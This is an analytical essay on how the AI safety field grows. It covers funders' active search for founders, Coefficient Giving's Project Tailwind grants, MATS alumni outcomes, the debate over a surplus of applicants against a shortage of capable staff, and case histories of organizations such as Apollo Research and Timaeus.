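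Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a board has done its job. Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, turned its research tool Elicit into a separate company in 2023. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit was worth $100 million on paper by early 2025, and the contractor objected that donors had paid for the research behind a for-profit business.

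Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's co-founders, defended the deal in reply. He estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime, and that selling its shares in Elicit had recovered $8 million, which an independent board could now spend on charitable projects. He also thought Elicit was doing good by helping researchers. If his figures are right, most of the donors' money was recovered. But both he and the contractor were guessing at what the donors thought.

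Concern about inexperienced founders was also one reason Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding new organizations. Ajeya Cotra described this bar in 2023, saying Open Philanthropy might pay for a promising researcher's doctorate but not for the same person's new organization.

Cotra didn't say what complications earlier grants of this kind had caused. Her second reason for caution was unrelated to the founders. She was handling technical safety grants alone, and senior staff hadn't had time to develop a policy on new organizations, so each proposal for one took more of her time than an ordinary grant. She said she was very uncertain and could imagine changing her mind. Her comment is good evidence of how the largest funder behaved in 2023, before its policy changed, but weak evidence of how often new organizations fail.

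A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking personally, similarly expected that even if the fund doubled its donations, it would prioritize funding more independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organizations.

Hobbhahn thought that good management is difficult but that organizations can learn it if they prioritize it. He suggested that two to five people work together for half a year before committing to anything permanent. Such a trial would reveal some conflicts and weak research leads, but half a year is probably too short to show whether a founder can manage twenty people.

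MATS found in its interviews that established organizations are short of supervisors too. If twelve teams of four each lack an experienced researcher, merging them produces an organization of 48 people that still needs twelve experienced researchers. A merger helps when someone else takes over fundraising from a few experienced people, so they can spend more time supervising.

### Whether rapid growth lowers quality

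Kidd's essay mentions an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. He answered that leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year and didn't seem worried about dilution. A critic replied that this growth had been bad for the world and so was a poor example. Kidd agreed that the growth was bad, but thought it was also bad for safety work to fall behind.

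Growth could do damage by leaving newcomers too little time to learn from people already in the field. If a field grows by a factor of *g* each year and nobody leaves, people in their first year make up 1 − 1/*g* of it. That is 20% at the 25% growth that Kidd reported, and 44% at the 78% growth needed for his upper goal. At Hobbhahn's tenfold growth every two years it is 68%, so newcomers would outnumber the people they were learning from by about two to one.

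The field can achieve more even if its average quality falls. Imagine 100 researchers who each produce 10 units of useful work a year, joined by 100 newcomers who each produce 4. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. In this example, growth reduces the total only if the newcomers take up enough of the original researchers' time, or mislead them enough, to cut the original researchers' output by more than 40%.

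Kidd thought the field could protect itself with strict standards for grants and advanced training, moderation on its forums and, as a last resort, less funding. The critic, who had long experience selecting grantees, thought filtering would become harder as the field grew. Rejected applicants feel they deserve a place, so some learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and others press for lower standards. The critic compared this with elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

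Their sharpest disagreement was over MATS. Kidd said that its standards had risen with every round for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. The critic thought it obvious that the typical participant had become weaker over the last few rounds, and claimed that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all gone up, although he had no charts to show.

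A third person, who took part in both the fourth and eighth rounds, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered fewer very impressive people in the eighth round, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some people in that round didn't seem to have thought much about the risk of extinction, though most were very concerned about it.

Both accounts could be right, because Kidd was mostly measuring technical skill, while the critic cared mostly about whether people understood the risks and could decide what to work on. MATS could have improved on the first and declined on the second as it took on more experimental projects. The critic suggested comparing ratings from the same mentors over time, which would help settle the matter, since a rising average across all mentors could mean only that newer mentors want different things.

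A related complaint is that growth pulls people towards easier problems. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, whose research he thought was important, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. The commenter later called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, but still disagreed with its choice of research.

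Concern about dilution is a reason for the whole field to grow more slowly. If Anthropic hires 500 inexperienced people, they are just as inexperienced as they would be if spread across a hundred new groups. The concern supports a high bar for new organizations in particular only if established ones are better at choosing and training people. There seems to be no study comparing the quality of AI safety research in large and small organizations.

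### Which organizations would grow

Hobbhahn's readers had already pointed out that large groups are hard to coordinate and slow to change direction. According to Hobbhahn, Redwood had wanted to expand fairly quickly but decided in 2023 to shrink again. He considered it a mostly successful experiment despite recent public criticism because, even on a harsh reading, it had trained many talented researchers. McAleese estimated that Redwood had about ten people in 2025, yet it was one of the two groups that OpenAI called in a year later.

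AI companies have the most money to hire. The critic of Kidd's essay said that anyone who only wants a larger field should send people to companies like Anthropic and DeepMind, which can hire a great many, but thought the consequences would often be bad. A company may also grow without expanding its safety teams. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A company's own safety staff can't provide an outside check on it, however many there are.

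Universities could be a better place to expand. They already have payrolls, offices and professors who supervise junior researchers. One of Hobbhahn's readers pointed out that about three quarters of AI publications came from universities and similar institutions, but only a few academic groups worked on safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers who built their own institutions outside academia escaped some of its burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. However, usually only a professor can start or enlarge a university group, so someone without a job can't take this route alone.

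### When too few organizations share one strategy

In *The Flood* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety has too few advocacy organizations in Washington. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and many of them to spend money on politics. He thought only a handful of groups would be able to use that money, most of them committed to similar tactics.

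Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Leicht thought the safety gains were real, but prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

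He traced this to two earlier decisions. The groups had bet that public concern about AI would grow and bring them a better deal later. They had also joined child-safety campaigners, unions and populists to defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and most of those allies would never accept a bill that overrode state laws in exchange for narrow safety rules. Leicht found both decisions reasonable, but he complained that no other well-funded safety group was there to support the bill, so a politician with a similar idea might conclude that pursuing it wasn't worth the trouble.

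Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and doubted that it would have passed anyway. The same history can also support the opposite view. The contractor for MATS credited the defeat of Senator Ted Cruz's AI initiative to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. A dozen small groups with different strategies might have failed to defeat it. The alliance that won the earlier fight also made compromise harder in the next one.

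Leicht doesn't favour every kind of growth. He had earlier opposed attempts to create a popular movement, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he wanted a movement varied enough that policymakers wouldn't treat all safety advocates as the same. He values disagreement among organizations, which a large number of similar ones wouldn't provide.

The argument partly applies to research. When nobody knows which approach will work, it helps to have groups whose leaders choose different ones, but new research groups often choose similar ones. Of the 15 technical groups founded in 2024 on McAleese's list, six worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and another seven on language model safety or AI security. A commenter on Kidd's essay worried that the usual advice to founders, such as joining an incubator and asking for feedback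 on a pitch, leads to a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability lab. The commenter thought the best reason to found an organization is that everyone else is neglecting a problem.

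## The case for recruiting founders to fill named gaps

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, also wants many more AI safety organizations. He starts from the work that nobody is doing, whereas Hobbhahn started from the people who couldn't find jobs. Muehlhauser (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that could make the arrival of very powerful AI go better had no significant project behind them.

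### The missing work

Muehlhauser listed seven gaps in December 2025 and said there were many more. In May 2026, Muehlhauser added others in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* and wrote that dozens of new projects were needed.

| Gap | What a new project would do | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected countries | Develop AI policy and advise governments where few people do so | December |
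| Model specifications | Write and promote better rules for how a company's AI models should behave | December |
| Information security | Build software that protects a model during development and use, or blocks attempts to steal it | December |
| Monitoring | Detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems that people are already using | December |
| De-escalation | Give companies and countries better ways to calm a crisis | December |
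| Incident reporting | Track and report AI accidents more reliably | December |
| Checking agreements | Develop technology that shows whether countries are keeping to a treaty on AI | December and May |
| Company scorecards | Rate AI companies in a way that outsiders trust | May |
| Reasoning monitors | Read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to catch bad behaviour | May |
| Auditors | Provide more specialized outside checks on AI companies | May |

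Some of this work already existed, but Muehlhauser thought it was too small or not sophisticated enough. Much of it needs engineers, security specialists or people who can deal with governments, but fellowships mostly train researchers. Neither post explains how his team chose the gaps or which matter most, so readers can't tell whether all of them are worth filling.

According to Muehlhauser, the gaps remain mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they want done. Open calls do attract plenty of research proposals. The first round of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 of the applications. Many academics can apply to such a fund with an idea close to their existing work, without leaving their university. Far fewer people have a plan for checking compliance with an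 AI treaty, and those who do may have to quit their jobs to build an organization around it.

### Active grantmaking

Muehlhauser's alternative to waiting for applications is active grantmaking. Grantmakers identify a gap and outline a project that would fill it, look for a suitable founder, and then help that person start the project quickly and on a large scale.

In his December description, the last step was to convince the founder to take the money. He evidently had in mind people with other plans, since people who need a job rarely need convincing. He also expected the project to change to fit the founder's strengths and views on strategy, which gives the founder a chance to correct a bad plan.

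The help can continue after the grant. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replying to comments on the May post, said that grantmakers advise on strategy and help new projects find key staff. One of her colleagues had worked with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent security problems, and Heron then started programmes to address them.

All this takes much more staff time than judging applications. By May, Muehlhauser's team had closed an open call for proposals to make time for it, though he would have preferred to do both.

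He reported great success with the method, much of it from finding people outside his team's immediate networks. He didn't name those founders or say how many attempts had failed. One commenter thought the key question was whether active grantmaking works, and hadn't seen evidence that would justify confidence in it. Another suggested a few possible successes, including some research organizations set up by the nonprofit Convergent Research, but found the overall picture confusing.

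A third commenter, who had done some incubator work, thought it was usually more effective to found one organization yourself than to get other people to found two. A vision is hard to pass on, and anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something just as good. Less is lost by recruiting a founder whose current job contributes little to safety, or whose work a colleague can easily take over.

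A fair test would require tracking everyone Coefficient Giving approached, including those who declined and those whose projects closed, and asking what they would otherwise have done. Muehlhauser's own impression of success is weak evidence without that comparison.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened its search for founders to the public. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that helping to create missing organizations was part of the funder's job, a marked change from Cotra's caution in 2023. The post singled out employees of the leading AI companies as people who might achieve more by starting their own projects.

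In *Project Tailwind*, its description of the programme, Coefficient Giving calls for "philanthropic founders", meaning entrepreneurs who care more about solving big problems than making big profits. It also announces talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, more direct outreach, and pitch days and workshops with partner organizations.

Coefficient Giving also has a public form, but expects many of its most promising leads to come through scouts, referrals and events (*We want the world's top talent at the helm*). It invites people with a strong track record to use the form and warns that it may not answer everyone. It automatically rejects proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI and any that its software identifies as AI-written. People with no contacts in the field can still apply, but they have fewer ways to get noticed.

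Candidates can have a strong record without having founded anything. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists several kinds of experience that may each be enough to make a candidate attractive, including building security-critical systems, auditing, deep expertise in machine learning, and a record of spotting talented people. Candidates can choose from a published list of initiatives or propose something else. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026) describes the listed initiatives as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about what to build.

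The funding comes in stages:

| Stage | Amount | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organization and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | None stated | Start a large organization with an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

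Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch to the team in a short meeting. The strongest may go straight to the pitch. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for seed funding after three months. Individuals can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, but seed funding requires an entity or a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient Giving will consider public benefit corporations but doesn't expect to fund other for-profit companies. It encourages founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries.

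The starter grant Hobbhahn proposed in 2023, $500,000 to $1.5 million for a five-person group, falls within the pre-seed range, so funding of that size is now available to at least some founders. Tailwind doesn't exclude the groups he had in mind, but it wants people with unusual skills or achievements and looks for many of them through personal contacts.

Coefficient Giving also says that anyone unwilling to commit considerable time over several years should consider joining an important team instead of founding an organization. It strongly recommends that would-be founders first talk to people who may already be working on the problem, and it will consider funding a new team inside an existing organization. Coefficient Giving thus concedes much of the previous section's case for enlarging established groups, since founders have to explain why the work needs a separate organization.

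Tailwind is too new to judge, because even a founder who received the shortest pre-seed grant in its first weeks could still be spending the money in June 2027.

### Whom the money has backed so far

Coefficient Giving approved two large grants shortly before Tailwind opened, and used both in the launch post as examples of how it now works.

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), he then took leave from the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers on precise methods for measuring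 AI's risks.

Coefficient Giving gave the institute an initial $10 million, approving the grant 12 days after its first conversation with Tsimerman. His achievements are in mathematics, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he had run an organization before. That experience may matter less here than recruiting other mathematicians, which a Fields medallist is unusually well placed to do. *Open Thread 451* reported that the institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027. If it succeeds, it will bring new people into the field but offer few places to fellowship graduates who aren't mathematicians.

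The other grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit established in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution works on mathematical and experimental methods for showing that an AI system will do what people intend, and plans to use AI for part of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the grant to Resolution the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far.

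The base grant alone would pay for between 72 and 216 of Hobbhahn's five-person groups for a year. Resolution argues that the money should be concentrated because AI companies develop their models with fast feedback and enormous resources, while much of the comparable safety research happens at academic speed or in small nonprofits. It wants a critical mass of leading researchers in closely connected teams. If the work requires that, splitting the grant among a hundred inexperienced groups wouldn't achieve the same thing. But a mistake in Irving's overall strategy would affect far more of the money than a mistake by one small group.

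Making the last third conditional limits the loss if Resolution can't find enough people, but not if it hires enough people for the wrong research.

The Resolution grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Both grants look quick for a method that supposedly takes so much staff time, but the timings exclude any work done before the first conversation to find a gap and a founder. In announcing the grants, neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution said who had approached whom. The two cases show what sort of founder the money backs, but they are poor evidence of how well headhunting works.

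An earlier example is AVERI, an institute that calls for independent safety audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to employ 14 staff and operate for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders included Coefficient Giving. The full budget works out at about $464,000 per employee per year, well above Hobbhahn's upper figure of $300,000. Muehlhauser still listed auditors as a gap four months later, so an experienced founder and several million dollars hadn't closed it.

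### Whether generalists are scarcer than researchers

Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, argued in spring 2026 that the most severe shortage in AI safety is of competent generalists, meaning people who can run programmes, manage others, recruit, make grants or found organizations. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

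They counted more than 20 research fellowships and, like Zurek, expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They expected about seven fellowships for other kinds of work to train around 300. Programmes for people who want to build up the field led to only an estimated 5 to 10 field-building hires a year. A junior researcher can move through well-known courses and fellowships, but a junior organizer often has to run a university group and hope for a job offer.

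The research programmes train roughly seven or eight times as many people as the others, but Kairos and Constellation also estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in non-research jobs. Training may therefore be about equally plentiful for both kinds of work, relative to the number of people already doing each.

Their evidence from hiring is stronger. They wrote that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for other work often attracts zero to five qualified ones, even when hundreds of people apply. They based this impression on their own experience and on organizations they knew, and they gave no count of vacancies.

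Much also depends on their definition of qualified, which required general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. An excellent programme manager from a hospital or a charity might lack the last. They defended the knowledge requirement by distinguishing two kinds of operations work. An outsider can do specialized work such as finance or law well, but they thought someone new to the field would miss valuable opportunities in looser work such as managing programmes. This distinction may explain why Hobbhahn easily found operations staff while Barnes's hiring managers struggled to find chiefs of staff.

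Kairos and Constellation had an interest in the conclusion, because the same post advertised their remedy, the Generator Residency. The residency offered 15 to 30 people three months in summer 2026 to develop and run their own projects, with a budget, office space and mentors. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two programmes that had come out of it by November: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

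M3 is close to the security training that Zurek had identified as a gap that spring. So at least one project from a programme meant to develop generalists has addressed an already named need. Its founder did not need a Fields Medal or $160 million to start it. But launching a training programme is easier than running one well for years, and both projects are only months old.

### The complaint of rejected applicants

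Many people who hear that talent is scarce have repeatedly applied for jobs and been turned away. They said so in the comments on Muehlhauser's May post, which asked people to apply for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving. He wrote that his team had extended the deadline because it had too few applications, and that it routinely hired fewer people than planned.

One commenter called this tone-deaf and insulting. The commenter wrote that employers encourage anyone in doubt to apply, then reject people for lacking experience the advertisement hadn't asked for, and that applicants waste hours on applications nobody will seriously consider. The commenter strongly doubted that any of these employers received fewer than ten qualified candidates per post, and suspected that some liked being able to report a tiny acceptance rate.

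A later commenter posted the rejection email for these jobs, which said there had been over 1,500 applications. It said successful candidates had tended to know the field well, propose strong projects and reason carefully in a short written test. The commenter took the number of applications as proof that the shortage was imaginary.

Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had written that the funder needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Another reader replied that, if so, the funder should say so in its advertisements, or thousands of clever people would apply for nothing.

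Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell's earlier comment, writing that some roles need years of experience but generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four colleagues hired at that stage who had directed a great deal of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. But his team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior either, but said that being bright wasn't enough.

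Muehlhauser was asked why he didn't hire the runner-up. He said that his team sometimes did, but that it kept a high bar for fit, partly because managers' time was scarce, and left posts empty when too few people met it. One reader replied that if managers were the problem, he should hire more of them. Another thought that hiring slightly weaker grantmakers would be better than leaving millions of dollars unspent.

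### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

The number of applications can't settle this dispute. Suppose 1,500 people apply for 20 jobs and 1% of the applicants could do the work well. The employer hires those 15, rejects 1,485 and still has five empty posts. The applicants can accurately describe a surplus of candidates even though the employer has a shortage of people who can do the work well.

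An employer that is too strict could produce the same result. If 3% could do the work well, there would be 45 suitable people and no shortage. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to compare the later performance of people who narrowly passed with that of similar people who narrowly failed and got comparable work elsewhere. The success of Muehlhauser's four young colleagues shows that beginners can do the job, but his team chose them because they looked exceptional, so their success is little evidence about the people it rejected.

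Kairos and Constellation reported plenty of qualified applicants for research and very few for other work. If jobs went unfilled only because employers were too proud to hire ordinary people, research posts should be hard to fill as well. The pattern fits a surplus of junior researchers and a shortage of organizers, although employers may apply vaguer standards to organizers.

The evidence on founders is thinner, because nobody seems to have counted how many searches failed. Muehlhauser's gaps could still be open because few people can fill them, or because his team hasn't had time to look. He gave some support to the second explanation when he wrote that grantmakers could find more founders by spending more time searching, often outside their own networks. The apparent shortage of founders may therefore be partly due to too little searching.

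More founders could eventually reduce the surplus if they can supervise beginners. Meanwhile, employers could, with little effort, follow the suggestion in the narrower complaint and state the experience they expect. Tailwind partly does this by describing who shouldn't apply. It also says that many of its best leads will probably come from elsewhere, so applicants know before they start that they may never hear back.

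## Whether people without a post become founders

Hobbhahn wanted new organizations because employers were turning away so many able people. Project Tailwind mostly looks for founders with a strong track record, who could do well elsewhere. As the surplus of applicants grows, the field will gain new employers if a shortage of jobs is enough to produce founders, but it may just see more applications for the same jobs if most founders are people with other offers.

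Nobody seems to have counted the rejected applicants who went on to found organizations. The closest evidence is a statistic from MATS's advertising, several surveys of its fellows, and what individual founders have written about their careers.

### What the MATS figure counts

In autumn 2025, MATS told prospective applicants that 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. Its examples were Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs.

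The wording has varied. In his appeal for donations, Kidd wrote that 10% of the same alumni had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". A team can be a new group inside an AI company or a government institute, which adds no new employer to the field. For the summer 2026 round, MATS said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded start-ups, omitting the word "active" and the cut-off date.

Counting only active start-ups leaves out people whose organizations have closed, so the share who ever founded something may be higher than 10%. Counting teams raises the figure by including people who never started an organization. MATS published no list of founders with the figure, so readers can't work out how much either choice changes it.

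The figure also counts people rather than organizations, so two alumni who start a company together count twice. MATS had 446 alumni when it opened the summer 2026 round, including some who graduated in 2025. Ten percent of those who graduated before 2025 is therefore fewer than 45 people, and they started fewer organizations than that.

More importantly, the calculation includes only people who won a place at MATS. It leaves out the applicants MATS rejected, who make up much more of the surplus. It also doesn't distinguish founders who had job offers from those who didn't, so someone who left Google to start a company counts the same as someone who started one after twenty job rejections.

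### What alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. Since MATS, just over half had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

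The survey mentioned founding an organization only as an example in an open question about other important outcomes. MATS told people it expected most of them to skip the question, and about a fifth answered it. The answers MATS chose to publish include the founding of Apollo, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, but they are too selective to show how often people founded organizations.

The founders described how MATS had influenced them. According to the responses about them, Apollo wouldn't exist without the programme, and Cadenza probably wouldn't. PRISM Eval's founder thought MATS had sped things up by more than six months. According to the response about Timaeus, its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but more than a year later. None of the founders mentioned a failed job search, although the question didn't ask about one.

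Another respondent had spent years applying for every AI safety job that fitted their personal constraints. They found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they could contribute much. Founding an organization would probably bring someone in that position more of the same insecurity, and they would also have to worry about other people's salaries.

MATS asked the same people about job applications and founding, so it could check whether the founders had received fewer job offers than other alumni. The comparison would be weak because there were so few founders, but it would be better than any evidence now available. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The published analysis covers employers, publications and funding but doesn't give the share of respondents who founded organizations. Successful alumni were also more likely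 to reply, according to the analysis.

### What fellows did after the programme

The most useful evidence on people without a job comes from a small follow-up by MATS. In spring 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension to continue their research, and 16 of them answered questions about their plans near the end. Almost all 16 hoped to join an existing safety organization, and at least 60% were worried about how few jobs there were and how many people wanted them. Some were interested in starting an organization. Those with doubts about starting one cited the difficulty of finding steady funding and competing with better-funded groups.

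About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 people. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, and three had no paid work. One had co-founded an organization, Decode Research, and had planned to do so before leaving the programme.

In this group, nobody is known to have turned to founding because a job search failed. People who didn't get the job they wanted more often did research alone or kept looking. MATS attributed the three cases of unemployment partly to a lack of backup plans and to gaps in technical skill or research experience. Those gaps would also make it hard to lead a research group.

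Eighteen people are too few to show that this kind of founding is rare. At most nine of them, the independent researchers and the unemployed, could have been unable to get a job. If one in ten such people eventually founded something, there would still be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of finding no founder among nine. Five months is also a short time to find co-founders and money.

### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn is the best-documented case of a founder whom employers had turned down. He was doing a doctorate in machine learning when he applied for AI safety jobs in late summer 2022. He wrote in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* that he first settled on a fallback plan, to research independently and improve his skills, and then ruled out every employer he liked less than that plan. He estimated that he had about a 50% chance of getting at least one offer from the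 rest.

He reached the final stage with several employers and later thought each had been right to choose someone else. In one interview he couldn't answer some detailed questions about the alignment problem. He knew at once he would be rejected, but the experience made him think harder about the problem and change his research agenda.

Hobbhahn then joined the winter 2022–23 round of MATS. He had decided to work on detecting deceptive AI through experiments, and he planned to do this at a company if one hired him, or otherwise on a grant or his own savings. He wrote that he started Apollo because nobody was working on exactly what he found most important.

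Both reasons for founding apply to Hobbhahn. He saw a gap, but he would have been content to work on it as an employee, so he might well not have founded Apollo if he had been offered a job in 2022. The rejections alone didn't lead him to found an organization, since his fallback was to work alone.

Hobbhahn also found a team at MATS. In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let future colleagues see one another's work before committing to anything. The quotation is an advertisement for MATS, but it agrees with the survey response about Apollo.

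The gap was also narrower than his phrase suggests. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, was already testing AI models for dangerous abilities. In its 2023 launch announcement, Apollo Research said it would focus on deception and study the inside of models as well as their behaviour. It added that a second, fairly independent team would be worth having even if the two were otherwise alike.

Apollo began with eight people, many of whom had worked together before. It had enough money to start but estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, or about $192,000 for each member of the starting team. A founder with no job offers could evidently meet the funder's higher standard for new organizations, at least with a concrete agenda and seven colleagues.

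Apollo is now one of the field's clear successes. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and had raised money from investors to develop products. The developers of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have included Apollo's tests in their safety documents (Foresight Institute, *Marius Hobbhahn*). Apollo also sells software that monitors AI agents as they write code.

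This history covers one founder's job search. The other seven members of the starting team may have had offers or left good jobs, in which case Apollo was started by a mix of people with and without alternatives.

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland attended the same MATS round as Hobbhahn. According to Timaeus, he had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had already co-founded a health-technology start-up. He also worked as a research assistant in a university AI safety group. Daniel Murfet, his co-founder at Timaeus, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.

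Hoogland has said that Timaeus grew out of a research interest. At MATS he became curious about how AI systems develop during training, then helped organize two conferences on the subject, which led to a research agenda. He didn't mention applying for jobs, so it isn't clear whether anyone had turned him down. Murfet clearly had an alternative. He kept his research group in Melbourne going while Timaeus got started, and eventually gave up a tenured position to direct research at Timaeus.

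Timaeus began as a six-month project. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) traces Timaeus's first $143,000, in August 2023, to regrantors, who each get a budget from the funding platform Manifund to award as they see fit. Timaeus's launch announcement named the four people who led that grant, including Ryan Kidd and Evan Hubinger, who had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS. The fellowship had thus introduced Hoogland to people who could judge his work and fund more of it. An applicant whom MATS rejected would have had to find such people some other way.

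Timaeus received a second grant, of $455,000, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn. Even so, in early 2024 it had only enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rates for AI safety research. Someone with savings or a university salary can put up with that more easily than someone who has been out of work for a year.

In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. Geoffrey Irving and Resolution's other founding members came from the UK's AI Security Institute, so they didn't lack jobs. Resolution wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it didn't plan to hire researchers who still needed substantial mentorship, and it acknowledged that this might reduce their opportunities. It also wrote that too few experienced researchers were available to join founding teams, and that its own recruiting might worsen the shortage.

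Timaeus grew from a small project into part of one of the field's best-funded organizations within three years. But most of the resulting jobs aren't open to recent trainees, who make up much of the surplus of job seekers.

### Cadenza Labs and two other cases

Cadenza Labs, originally called NotodAI, also started during that MATS round. In September 2023, one of its members replied to *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the team broadly agreed with Hobbhahn and was looking for money to continue. Neither the reply nor the survey response about Cadenza mentioned job applications, so its founders may have lacked job offers or preferred to work together.

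Cadenza and Timaeus came out of the same fellowship in the same year, and Hobbhahn named the research of both as worth $500,000 or more. Timaeus attracted millions of dollars, but Cadenza still had only about three people in 2025. Looking only at Timaeus would give a much more optimistic view of what happens when fellows start a group.

Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, found paid work before he founded a company. After MATS he was a contractor for METR and tested GPT-4 before its release. He then co-founded PRISM Eval and built a system that automatically looks for ways to make AI models misbehave. By 2026 he was founding another company, WeaveMind. He described all this in a short profile for MATS, but didn't say whether METR had offered him a permanent job or why he moved on from PRISM Eval.

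Thomas Larsen left a job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to start the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He has since left the center and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Founding was less of a personal risk for him than for someone whom employers had repeatedly rejected, because he could get another job in the field afterwards.

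MATS chose these people for its website or named their organizations in its reports, so they are not a random sample. People whose groups closed after three months rarely appear there. If those people had fewer job offers than Larsen or Murfet, the published histories make founders look better connected than they are on average.

### Two people who wanted to found something

The comments on Hobbhahn's essay include two people whose plans hadn't led to an organization, and whose stories would normally go unrecorded.

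The first was an experienced data scientist and machine learning engineer who had led a team in an earlier job. He had worked on alignment independently for about a year and a half, partly on a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Many safety organizations had rejected him during that time. He was tired of working alone and was considering a part-time job outside the field just to have colleagues again. He also wanted to start an organization and thought he had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy and enough experience to manage them.

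He invited readers to found something with him or interview him for a job. He later added a note that the comment had connected him with a good position.

He seemed to be the sort of founder Hobbhahn was hoping for, but he took a good job when one appeared. This suggests that an organization was partly a way for him to get colleagues and steady work. It also suggests that the shortage of openings wasn't his only problem, because an employer had room for him and a year and a half of applications hadn't matched them.

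The second had spent about four months working full-time on interpretability and was open to starting a lab. A few friends with doctorates, who disliked their software jobs, were interested in joining for a year or more if there was money. This person had applied to a few incubators and venture capital funds without success, and hoped a co-founder would strengthen future applications.

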